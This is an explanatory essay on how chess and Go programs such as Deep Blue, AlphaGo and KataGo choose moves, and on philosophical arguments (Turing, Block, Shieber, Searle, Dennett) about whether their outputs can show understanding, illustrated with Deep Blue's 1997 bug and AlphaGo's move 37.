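# Judging the competence of game-playing and other specialised AI systems from their outputs

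## How game-playing systems choose moves, and what competence means

A chess or Go program is a specialised optimiser, a system built or trained to maximise one fixed measure, such as the chance of winning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a Go professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became a standard example of machine creativity, and people have argued ever since about what such outputs reveal. A strong move could come from a grasp of the game or from a great deal of calculation without one. To tell which, one first needs to know how the programs choose moves.

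### The game tree

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and chance plays no part. Such a game can be drawn as a tree. The current position is the root, every legal move is a branch leading to a new position, and every path ends in a final result. AlphaGo's designers scored a finished game +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, regardless of elegance or margin.

In principle, a program can find perfect play by working backwards from the ends of the game tree, where the results are known. One step earlier, the player to move chooses the branch with the best result, and the position takes that branch's value. Repeating this step gives a value for every position back to the root. In symbols, *v*(*s*) = max over moves *a* of −*v*(*s*′), where *s*′ is the position after move *a*. The minus sign is needed because one side's gain is the other's loss.

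In practice the tree is far too big to search completely. With *b* legal moves per position and a game of *d* moves, it holds about *b*^*d* sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, puts *b* at about 35 and *d* at about 80 for chess, and *b* at about 250 and *d* at about 150 for Go. That is roughly 10^123 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go. So every real program prunes the tree. It can cut the depth by stopping early and estimating who is winning, or cut the breadth by ignoring most of the moves.

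### Deep Blue

Deep Blue relied mainly on searching quickly and on estimating well how good a position was. From the current position, it generated its possible moves, the replies, the replies to those, and so on down to a limited depth. It scored the positions at that depth with an evaluation function, a formula that added up features such as material and king safety, using weights that its engineers and their grandmaster advisers had largely tuned by hand. It then passed the scores back up the tree, taking the best score for itself at its own turns and the worst at its opponent's, and played the move with the best resulting score. During the search, it skipped branches that could no longer affect the choice. Special-purpose chips let it examine more than a hundred million positions a second.

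The chess knowledge came from people. Hernández-Orallo (2014) even says in *AI Evaluation* that the research team actually defeated Kasparov, with the help of a powerful computer.

### AlphaGo

Nobody managed to write a comparable formula for Go, so DeepMind trained neural networks instead. A policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. A value network estimates who will win from that position, as a single number. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the human player's next move, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted 57.0% of moves correctly on positions it had not trained on.

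On its turn, AlphaGo runs many simulations from the current position, each with four stages. This procedure is called Monte Carlo tree search.

1. *Selection.* The program walks down the part of the tree it has already built, at each position taking the move with the highest *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average evaluation from all earlier simulations that went through that move. The bonus *u* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of visits so far.
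2. *Expansion.* At the edge of the tree the program may add a new position. It runs the policy network there once and stores the probabilities.
3. *Evaluation.* The program judges the position it has reached in two ways: by the value network's estimate *v*, and by the result *z* of a quick game played out to the end with a much cruder policy. It blends them as (1 − λ)*v* + λ*z*. An even mix, λ = 0.5, worked best.
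4. *Backup.* The program adds this evaluation to the running average *Q* of every move on the path, and raises each visit count by one.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the best average. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, explains that visit counts are less sensitive to outliers. A move simulated only twice can have a high average by luck, but a move gets thousands of visits only if its average stays high.

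The bonus term helps explain surprising moves. Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 0.40 and another 0.02. At first the search goes almost entirely to the favourite. After 20 visits, though, the favourite's bonus is proportional to 0.40/21, or about 0.019, while the unvisited move's is proportional to 0.02. Unless the favourite's average evaluation is clearly better, the search now tries the other move. If the evaluations there are high, the search keeps returning to it, and the system can end up playing a move that the policy network rated as improbable.

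The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 got its candidate moves from a network trained to imitate people, so at least some of those moves probably looked human. Silver and colleagues also had a second policy network, trained further by playing games, that beat the imitating network more than 80% of the time. Yet the imitating network worked better inside the search, presumably, they say, because people pick a varied set of promising moves.

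### Playing without search

A policy network can also play without a tree search. The program feeds in the position and picks a move from the probabilities the network outputs. AlphaGo's stronger policy network won 85% of its games this way against Pachi, then the best open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to play chess. They used 10 million games in which Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine, had supplied the value of each legal move. One variant predicts the value of every available move, and the program plays the move with the highest value. Their best network reached an Elo rating (a number computed from game results) of 2895 in fast games against people on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster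 level, but it did not fully match Stockfish. Its training still depended on search, because Stockfish's searches produced the training values. Only measurements inside such a network could settle whether it also learns to look ahead within its own calculation.

### Self-play, KataGo and Leela Chess Zero

AlphaGo's stronger policy network got its extra strength from self-play, in which a system learns by playing against versions of itself. The current network played a randomly chosen earlier version, and training then adjusted its weights to make its moves from games it won more probable and its moves from games it lost less probable. DeepMind varied the opponent to keep the network from fitting too closely to its current version. But every opponent was still an earlier version of the same network, so the training games never included a style of play that none of those versions produced.

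AlphaGo's successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned without human games, starting from the rules and random play. Each uses a single network, trained to predict both the moves that the tree search selects and the winner of the game. The search runs during training as well as during play. As the network improves, so does the search, which then produces better moves for the network to learn from. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

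DeepMind never released these networks, so most outside research now uses two open systems with the same basic design. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, plays Go. Its network also predicts the final score and who will own each point of the board, and it trains on boards of several sizes. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that began in 2018, plays chess and generates its games on volunteers' computers. Anyone can download either system, play millions of games against it, or record what happens inside the network as it picks a move.

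### Performance, competence and understanding

Performance is how well a system does on a given occasion or test. Competence is the underlying capacity that the performance reflects, and it would also show under other suitable conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965 for language, where a tired speaker may garble a sentence but still know the grammar.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the idea to machines. Their running example is Kevin, who judges whether vases are real Ming or forgeries. He may fail in bad light even though he has the skill, and he may succeed without it, for example because he has seen every vase in the test before and remembers the labels.

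DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's value network on whole human games, in which successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result. The network memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained the network on 30 million self-play positions, each from a separate game, and the error was 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. Judged only by training error, the first network would have looked better, although it was less accurate on new games.

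Harding and Sharadin's definition is meant to account for both failures and flukes. Roughly, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to, across a suitable range of cases. A model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, which does not imply that the model has a will. As a practical test, they suggest altering the input to see whether the output changes when, and only when, the alteration matters to X.

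Harding and Sharadin have language models in mind, but the test fits Go quite well. Rotating the board by 90 degrees doesn't change the game, so the program's move should rotate too. If shifting one stone puts a safe group in danger, the program should usually respond. A program that fails both checks probably isn't reading the position, even if it has won many games. Harding and Sharadin admit that behaviour alone will never fully settle which explanation is best.

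Judging a program's competence also requires deciding what counts as the program. AlphaGo's policy network alone is a very different player from the same network with tree search. Harding and Sharadin treat whatever stays fixed across all the evaluations as part of the model, and the rest as background conditions. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) likewise ask evaluators to specify the system and, separately, the context it runs in, including how much computation it gets per answer. A claim that KataGo cannot handle some position is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much search KataGo had.

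Hernández-Orallo distinguishes two ways of evaluating AI systems. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does on a defined set of problems, usually by multiplying the expected result on each problem by the probability of meeting that problem and adding up the products. Ability-oriented evaluation tries to measure a property that allows the system to do well across a range of tasks, including ones it was not prepared for. Evaluators can simply apply a task, but an ability is a construct that they have to define before choosing exercises that require it.

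He advises using the first kind of evaluation for specialised systems and the second for general ones. This is sensible for an engineer who only wants a strong Go program, but it helps less in judging whether a system understands its domain. People mostly raise that question about specialised systems, and task scores don't measure understanding directly. The meaning of "understanding" is disputed. Here it means competence that rests on a grasp of how the domain works, and so carries over when conditions change.

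Competence, understanding and consciousness are separate questions, and one can study the first two while leaving the third open. For example, *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) proposes evaluating how systems use information without deciding whether they have experiences. Only competence and understanding are at issue here.

### Two programs with the same win rate

Two imaginary Go programs, A and B, each win 60 games out of 100 against the same club players on the standard board of 19 × 19 lines. The board is then enlarged to 21 × 21. Both programs run on the larger board without technical trouble, and the club players adjust. B now wins 57 games out of 100, while A wins 5.

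Suppose an inspection of the networks reveals the reason. Good players like to place early stones on the fourth line from an edge. B's network uses the distance to the nearest edge, while A's has learned that the sixteenth line from the left is a good place. That line is the fourth from the right on the standard board but the sixth from the right on the larger one, so A's stones there no longer secure the side. The two rules pick out the same points on every standard board, so ordinary games would never have shown the difference.

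In Hernández-Orallo's terms, the original test gave the larger board a probability of zero. If that probability is raised to one half, A's average falls to 32.5% while B's stays at 58.5%. Choosing the probabilities means deciding which competence matters. Someone who only plays on 19 × 19 boards has no reason to prefer B, and Harding and Sharadin would accept that A has an ability specific to that setting.

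A day of training on large boards might fix the problem, but this would not help a defender of A if, as Harding and Sharadin hold, a model is identified by its architecture and parameters. On that view, the retrained program is a new one, and its success is evidence about the training method, not about A. Halina makes the related point that AlphaZero's algorithm is general in that one can retrain it for another game, but what it has learned from one game does not transfer to the next.

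AlphaGo would do worse than A because its networks accept only 19 × 19 grids and so cannot represent a larger board. B's 57 wins are decent evidence of understanding as far as board size goes. Halina mentions Tibetan Go, a variant that awards extra points for holding all four corner points. Human players can usually adapt to such a rule once someone explains it, but B might well keep playing for ordinary territory, since its training never rewarded holding the corners.

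## Arguments about what outputs can prove

Programs A and B won equally often on the standard board, and only a larger board showed which had learned the better rule. Philosophers have argued over a harder case, in which a system with no understanding would pass every test anyone could set. If such a system is possible, outputs alone cannot prove understanding, though they might still be good evidence for it.

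### Turing's proposal

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he found too vague to discuss. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance over many rounds. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber quotes a simpler version from a 1952 BBC broadcast, in which the machine has to pretend to be a man and passes if the pretence is reasonably convincing.

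Turing offered his test as a sufficient but not a necessary condition for intelligence. He allowed that a machine might fail it because it thinks very differently from a person. AlphaGo cannot hold a conversation, but that is not evidence about how well it plays Go.

The principle behind the Turing test also applies to Go. Shieber reduces it to two premises: anything that passes the test gives sensible replies to what people type, and anything that gives sensible replies is intelligent. In the Go version, anything that answers every position with a sensible move understands Go. Monkeys at typewriters would very occasionally produce a good conversation by luck, so a careful defender of the principle asks for a general capacity to reply well. A single good game cannot establish that capacity.

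### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave a counterexample to the best version of this view that he could construct. He dropped the human judge because people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum, for example, wrote a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block also granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without circularity.

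1. On the view under attack, any system with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types is intelligent.
2. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. In principle, a large team with a generous grant could list every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible.
3. A machine could store the list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence. It can reply sensibly to anything for an hour.
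4. The machine is not intelligent. It only matches strings, and its programmers thought of every reply in advance.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block's conclusion is fairly modest. His argument excludes one very simple way of producing replies, but it doesn't require a system to process information as humans do. He imagines Martians who behave just as people do but whose minds process information quite differently, and he thinks it would be mere chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

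A behaviourist can resist step 4 by arguing that people normally judge intelligence by what someone can do, so perhaps Block has just given the word a new meaning. Block answers with an example in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones has Black against one and White against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. Every move he makes is of grandmaster quality, and he is certain to score one point out of two. People who learn of his method stop thinking of him as a chess genius, without redefining "genius".

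Block adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent even if a cosmic accident had produced the same list, with no clever programmers behind it, because its processing is too elementary. He says intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, but admits he can't say much more about it. This is enough for a counterexample, but it helps little in judging a program like AlphaGo, whose processing is far richer than a list's and still quite unlike a person's.

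### Perfect chess by lookup

Chess has real lookup machines, called endgame tablebases, for positions with few pieces left. A tablebase records the result, under perfect play, of every legal position with up to a certain number of pieces, including kings. Programmers build it by working backwards from every checkmate until they find no new positions.

A group at Moscow State University completed a set of chess endgame tables for seven pieces in 2012, which took up about 140 terabytes. A more compact set from 2018, which stores less about each position, covers about 424 trillion positions in about 18 terabytes, or roughly a third of a bit per position. The longest forced mate in the Moscow tables takes 549 moves, ignoring the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Strong players can make little sense of long stretches of this sequence.

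A program with an endgame table chooses a move by looking up the position that each legal move would lead to and picking the best. It never needs to look further ahead. It would pass the practical test that Harding and Sharadin suggest, because its play changes exactly when a change to the position matters. No endgame that the table covers could reveal that the program only looks up its moves.

A seven-piece chess tablebase closely resembles Block's machine, since both look up stored answers, but people actually use the tablebase. Block's programmers thought of the responses in advance, whereas the tablebase's moves were calculated, so its play doesn't reflect a grandmaster's insight. It plays perfectly with up to seven pieces but has no answer for positions with eight. If stalemate became a win, the whole table would have to be recalculated, while a decent club player would adjust in a few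 minutes. So perfect play across an entire domain doesn't imply understanding, in the sense of a grasp that carries over when conditions change.

### Why Go has no such table

Nobody can build a table that covers every position in full 19 × 19 Go. The computer scientist John Tromp calculated in 2016 that the board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) estimates from physics that the universe can hold at most about 10^120 bits of information. Even at one bit per position, the table would need about 10^50 times that capacity.

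Symmetry and compression would not shrink the table enough for it to fit. Rotating or reflecting the board and swapping the colours turns one position into as many as 16 equivalent ones, so storing only one of them reduces the table by at most a factor of 16. Compression as good as the chess tables' would reduce it by another factor of three. Each stored bit would still have to cover about 10^50 positions, and anything that managed this would be a rule for playing Go rather than a table.

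A cleverer designer would leave out positions that the program's own moves never allow. In the ideal case, this kind of saving cuts a game-tree search to about the square root of its size. If the same held for positions, about 10^85 would remain. That is below the limit on what the universe could store, but far more than any device that could be built would hold. A device the size of the Earth, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre, would hold about 10^39 bits.

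KataGo must calculate its moves in most positions, because it has no room to store them. Its network fits in a file of less than a gigabyte, which is fewer than 10^10 bits. If the opponent has ten plausible moves at each turn, ten turns already allow 10^10 different sequences, so a table of stored replies the size of that file would run out at about the opponent's tenth move. Different sequences often lead to the same position, so the table might last somewhat longer, but a game runs to about 150 moves.

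### Shieber's reply to Block

Shieber uses this kind of arithmetic to defend behavioural tests in general. He accepts that Block's machine is conceptually possible and asks what we can conclude when a real machine passes such a test. His argument has two steps, one about sampling and one about size.

Suppose a system counts as having a general capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible inputs. An examiner draws *k* inputs at random and passes the system if it handles more than three quarters of them. By a standard result in probability, a system below the one-half mark passes with probability less than e^(−*k*/16). With 1,000 inputs, that is about 1 in 10^27. Computer scientists call this procedure an interactive proof. The examiner knows how small the chance of error is and can reduce it by testing more inputs.

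The second step rules out memorising. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so a machine that stores its replies in *S* bits can handle only about log₂ *S* bits of conversation. English carries roughly one bit per letter, or about 17 bits per second at normal speaking speed. Shieber generously raises the capacity of the universe to 10^200 bits, but even that would cover only about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk.

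*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) also takes the speed of light into account, since a machine the size of the universe could not fetch its replies in time. This lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. For a machine one mile in radius, with a more realistic storage density, the limit is less than six seconds. The limit grows only logarithmically with size, so in a universe ten times as old, the original estimate rises by only 0.6 seconds.

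Block had already considered an objection of this kind, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett put to him at a conference in 1978. Dennett suggested that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this concedes his point, since it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. He also asked whether the system must avoid the explosion altogether, which people might fail to do, or only postpone it for long enough, which some version of his machine might manage.

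Block and Shieber can both be right. Block's claim is about the concept of intelligence, so one imaginable machine is enough to support it. Shieber's is about what we can infer when a machine passes the test in the actual universe, where outputs can reveal an inner property, the absence of a giant table, with a tiny chance of error. Shieber writes that his argument defeats Block's case against the Turing test, but that some other argument might still show that passing isn't sufficient for intelligence.

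The reply has a gap when applied to Go, because its error bound holds for inputs drawn at random from all possible ones. The positions in a hundred games against club players come from a small part of the range of possible positions, so good results in those games are much weaker evidence of how well the system plays elsewhere in that range.

The arithmetic has another gap, because it rules out huge tables but not compact tricks. Block suggested a hybrid machine with fewer stored conversations and a bag of tricks. Program A illustrates the problem, since its rule, "play on the sixteenth line from the left", takes no more storage than B's better rule. KataGo is too small to rely purely on memorising, but its size doesn't show whether the rules it has learned are good.

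### Searle and Dennett

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle raised an objection that no amount of testing could answer. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules for matching the symbols, the man passes out answers that read like a native speaker's, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program does no more than this man does, so running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

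Block's machine fails because its program is trivial, but Searle's argument covers every program, however sophisticated, so it can't help anyone choose between A and B. The best-known reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and still understand nothing. His critics say that the memorised system would then understand Chinese even though the man does not, and the debate has made little progress beyond this point for decades.

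Part of the trouble is that "understanding" has several meanings. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, separates views that tie it to competent behaviour, to the organisation of internal states, and to a connection between symbols and the world. Searle asks whether the symbols mean anything to the system. A program could adapt well to a larger board even if its symbols meant nothing to it. Searle's objection is also less pressing for Go than for language, because a Go stone stands for nothing outside the game.

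Dennett took nearly the opposite view, arguing that if people can reliably predict a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals, then it really does have them, in the only sense that matters. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. People can predict a chess computer from its physics or its design, but the practical way is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, then work out what it ought to do.

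In *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett recalls a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, even though nothing in the program's code stated such a rule. This is a good defence of describing programs in such terms, but it doesn't reveal much about how they work, since a tablebase, which only looks up precomputed results, also plays as if it wanted to win.

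Dennett later used the phrase "competence without comprehension" to describe skilled output from a process that does not understand what it is doing. Such output is common: termites build elaborate mounds without any plan of the mound, and a calculator adds without knowing what a number is. Dennett thought comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many competences working together, rather than being an extra ingredient. On this view, one strong skill is weak evidence of comprehension, and evaluators can look for more evidence by testing related skills, such as coping with a changed rule or recognising why a move failed.

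### Unlike systems with similar outputs

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment to raise Block's worry again about Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained further on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices very well, and its makers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues call the inference from matching outputs to matching mechanisms the ascription fallacy. Outputs alone don't establish which mechanism produced them, because many different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

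The researchers tested this on a game in which players choose one of two rockets, land on one of two planets, and then choose an alien who may hand over treasure. Each rocket usually flies to one particular planet, and each alien's chance of handing over treasure drifts over time. The researchers gave five general-purpose language models a file describing the game's rewards but did not train them on human choices. They then measured how much probability each model assigned to the choices people made.

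| System | Typical probability given to the human choice |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 60% |
| Best general model (Llama 4 Maverick) | 58% |
| Weakest general model (DeepSeek-R1) | 56% |
| Standard psychological model | 54% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The percentages are geometric means, converted from the scores Da Pelo and colleagues report. The comparison is rough because they had to estimate the general models' probabilities by asking each question 150 times, while Centaur's came directly from the model.

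A behaviourist has a good answer, which is that a further test of outputs could tell the systems apart. The file included what each alien would hand over on the current turn, which a human player learns only after choosing. When the researchers removed this information, the two models they retested fell to about 51% and 50%. The systems had matched on one score under one set of conditions, and changing the input showed how much the general models depended on the file. Underdetermination is a serious problem for any fixed benchmark, but it is less serious when an examiner can keep choosing new inputs.

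Da Pelo and colleagues also score systems on how closely their workings follow theories of human cognition. Centaur gets 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance but only 0.17 for structure, partly because it lacks the human limit of three or four items in working memory. Scoring structure this way makes sense for a model of the human mind, but Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) point out in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that human-like and human-level intelligence are independent. For example, having a better memory than its opponent does not make a Go program worse at Go.

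### Intelligence as a process

Block held that some processes disqualify a system from being intelligent. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that intelligence is itself a process of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of that process.

One paper distinguishes three grades of equivalence between systems. Weak equivalence means that two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs. Hard equivalence means that they also use the same algorithm and basic operations. The paper treats this as too strict a standard for comparing a computer with a brain. Strong equivalence lies between the two and requires that the systems' processes share seven general features: trial and revision, work that builds up over time, tolerance of uncertainty, response to feedback from the material,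 judgement about which problems are worth solving, answerability to others, and lasting change in the solver through practice.

By this standard, a tablebase is at most weakly equivalent to a perfect human endgame player. AlphaGo is harder to classify. Its search tries moves and revises its estimates of them, which looks like the first feature. Self-play training makes lasting changes to the network, but the finished network does not change between games. No specialised optimiser decides which problem is worth solving, because its designers set the target in advance.

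The behaviourist's best reply comes from the paper's own method. To measure process, Richardson and colleagues propose audits that give a solver an ill-posed problem, add new information halfway through, dispute its answer, or bring it back to the problem weeks later. All of these audits score behaviour, so a behaviourist can accept them and say that the mistake was to look only at final answers. Richardson and colleagues could respond that the audits are only a way of detecting the process, and that the process is what matters. The disagreement would then be about what intelligence is, and both sides could run the same tests.

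Defining intelligence this way also has a drawback. Richardson and colleagues accept that a solver with a worse answer could score higher because it went through a fuller process. That may be right for a student learning mathematics, but scoring a Go player this way measures something other than competence at Go.

### Proof and evidence

Block's machine and the tablebase show that outputs cannot logically prove understanding, but that doesn't make them weak evidence. Few claims outside mathematics can be logically proved by observation, and measurements inside a network need interpreting too. Da Pelo and colleagues likewise say they don't regard behavioural fit as weak evidence, but that it cannot identify the mechanism by itself.

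The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it is under one explanation than under another. In symbols, with *U* for "the system understands" and *E* for the observed output:

odds of *U* after *E* = odds of *U* before *E* × P(*E* | *U*) / P(*E* | not *U*)

Programs A and B show how much the last fraction can vary with the choice of board, even when the output is the same kind of result. On the standard board, A and B are equally likely to win, so the fraction is 1 and a thousand wins would not help to tell them apart. On the larger board, B wins 57% of games and A wins 5%, so B is about 11 times as likely to win a single game. Three wins in a row there multiply the odds in favour of B over A by nearly 1,500.

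A program that plays Go on a full-sized board is so unlikely to work by looking up every move that we can ignore that explanation. The serious alternative to real understanding is that the program uses compact shortcuts that work in ordinary games. Evidence against this has to come from situations where a shortcut would lead to a different move than real understanding would. As with any other output, the weight of a single brilliant move depends on how likely a system without that understanding would have been to play it.

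## Surprising and human-seeming moves

Two moves from Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov show how easily people can misjudge a program from a single output. In game 1, Deep Blue played a terrible move because of a software bug, and Kasparov reportedly took it for deep calculation. In game 2, it played a very good move, and Kasparov suspected that a person had chosen it. Retellings often merge the two stories, which is easy to do because Deep Blue also made a bad mistake in game 2, and both mistakes came on move 44.

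### The bug in game 1

Deep Blue had Black in game 1 and was losing, with two of Kasparov's pawns advancing side by side towards promotion. On move 44 it moved a rook to d1, which did nothing to stop the pawns. Kasparov pushed a pawn and won the game.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explains the move in Stephanie Foo's radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. The program had found a move that would prolong the game, but at the last second a bug made it switch to another, which Campbell calls random. His colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu tells much the same story in the book *Behind Deep Blue*. According to Hsu, the same bug had made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training match, and a teammate fixed it the night after game 1. The chess programmer Robert Hyatt at first called the story nonsense in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*.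 He accepted that the bug was real after another member quoted Hsu's book, but he still thinks its supposed effect on Kasparov is idle speculation.

The statistician Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) made the story of that effect famous. In a version told in a University of Houston essay, Kasparov studied the move with his own chess computer and concluded that Deep Blue had played it to lure him into a long, losing sequence. He therefore took the apparent blunder as a sign of how far ahead Deep Blue could calculate.

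The evidence for this part of the story is weaker. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's own website, repeats it but credits Nate Silver, so the page isn't independent confirmation. Campbell heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night analysing the move. He suspects that Kasparov came to overestimate the machine and therefore missed a draw in game 2, but he says he doesn't know. Kasparov's aide told Foo that Kasparov found the idea ridiculous. Pride could explain that denial, but Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the match, describe him as exuberant after game 1 and say that the machine had played just as he expected. The bug is therefore close to certain, the misreading is plausible but second-hand, and the claim that it cost Kasparov the match is a guess.

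If Kasparov misread the move, his reasoning was still fairly sensible. When a strong human player makes a baffling move, a hidden idea is often the best explanation, because strong players rarely throw a game away for no reason. But programs have bugs, and a bug can produce a move that no player of the same strength would consider.

### The disputed moves in game 2

In game 2, Deep Blue had White and could have used its queen to win material. Instead, it exchanged a pair of pawns on move 36, then placed its bishop on e4, which ended Black's only real chance of counterplay. Most programs of the time would have taken the material. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger", and during the match he suggested that people might have been choosing its moves.

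Deep Blue's log, which Hyatt reproduces, gives a more ordinary explanation for the bishop move. The program ranked the queen move first until its search went one level deeper. The queen move's score then fell from 0.55 of a pawn to 0.32, and the bishop move scored 0.37, so the apparent sense of danger was a difference of 0.05 of a pawn. Hyatt's own program, Crafty, also started with the queen move and switched to the bishop move when it searched the position more deeply.

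Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, found that three leading engines of his day agreed with Deep Blue's pawn exchange. One of them, Komodo 8, showed that the queen move would also have kept a strong advantage if White had followed it with the same bishop move, so Deep Blue had played very well, but its plan wasn't the only good one.

Eight moves later, Deep Blue put its king on the wrong square, letting Kasparov force a draw by perpetual check. Kasparov missed this and resigned. When he learned of the draw, he asked how a machine that could find the bishop move could miss something so easy. Schaeffer and Plaat answer that Deep Blue could search far enough ahead to find the consequences of the bishop move, but the draw was a few moves beyond that depth.

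Kasparov assumed in his question that the two skills go together. They usually do in people, so one fine move from a grandmaster is good evidence about the next. In Deep Blue, both skills depended on how many moves ahead the relevant consequences lay, so a move that looked harder to a person could be easier for the machine.

### Moves 37 and 78

AlphaGo's most famous move, move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it down towards the edge. Professionals learned to play it on the third or fourth line. The commentator Michael Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then took it off, thinking there had been a mistake.

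Google, which owned DeepMind, estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. The figure presumably came from the policy network that imitated human players. Information theory offers a standard way to turn such a probability into an amount of surprise:

surprise in bits = log₂(1/*p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the observer assigned to the event. One toss of a fair coin carries one bit of surprise, because each result has a probability of one half. The surprise of move 37 is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, slightly more than that of 13 heads in a row.

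This figure measures how far the move was from human habit, not how good it was. There were about 325 empty points on the board. Suppose a model of human play gives 99% of the probability to 25 sensible moves and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other 300. Each of those 300 moves has a probability of 1 in 30,000, or a surprisal of about 14.9 bits. Each would be more surprising than move 37, but most would be dreadful. A program that chose among the empty points at random would play one of these 300 moves about 92% of the time.

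The figure also depends on which model makes the prediction. Move 37 is a natural candidate for a recent KataGo network used without search, which gives it a probability of about 25%, or only two bits of surprisal.

Measuring quality requires a different number, such as how much the move changes the probability of winning compared with the best alternative. Today's stronger Go programs rate move 37 as very good by this standard, but not decisive. Their estimate of who is winning hardly changes after it, they give other moves about the same value, and they rate Lee's reply as good.

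Lee had lost the first three games and was behind in the fourth when he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's on move 78. Google gave this move a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same as AlphaGo's move 37 two games earlier. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, his running report on the match, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis (2016) acknowledges that AlphaGo made a mistake on its next turn. He wrote on Twitter that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was still about 70% at move 79 and dropped sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that professionals found plainly bad, and Lee won.

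The low probability may help explain why Lee's move worked. If two moves have equal average evaluations, AlphaGo's search visits one with a probability of 0.40 about 4,000 times before the search bonus for one with a probability of 0.0001 is as large. AlphaGo may therefore have spent very little time on this move when looking ahead to Lee's possible replies.

AlphaGo probably made the later bad moves because it ignored the margin of victory. When such a program is clearly losing, it can prefer a move that works only if the opponent blunders, even if the move otherwise loses points. A human professional would normally keep the game close and wait. Commentators found AlphaGo's play strange both in game 2, when it was winning, and in game 4, when it was losing badly.

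### Was move 37 creative?

In a 2020 interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, calls the move a clear case of computers showing creativity, because people had neither known the idea nor expected it. He considers self-play itself a creative process, in which the system tries variations, keeps the ones that work, and builds on millions of these small discoveries.

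His better example is AlphaGo Zero, which had no human games to learn from. During 40 days of training, it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people play, called joseki. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study and play. This is stronger evidence than move 37 because it covers many games and other players have tested the new sequences.

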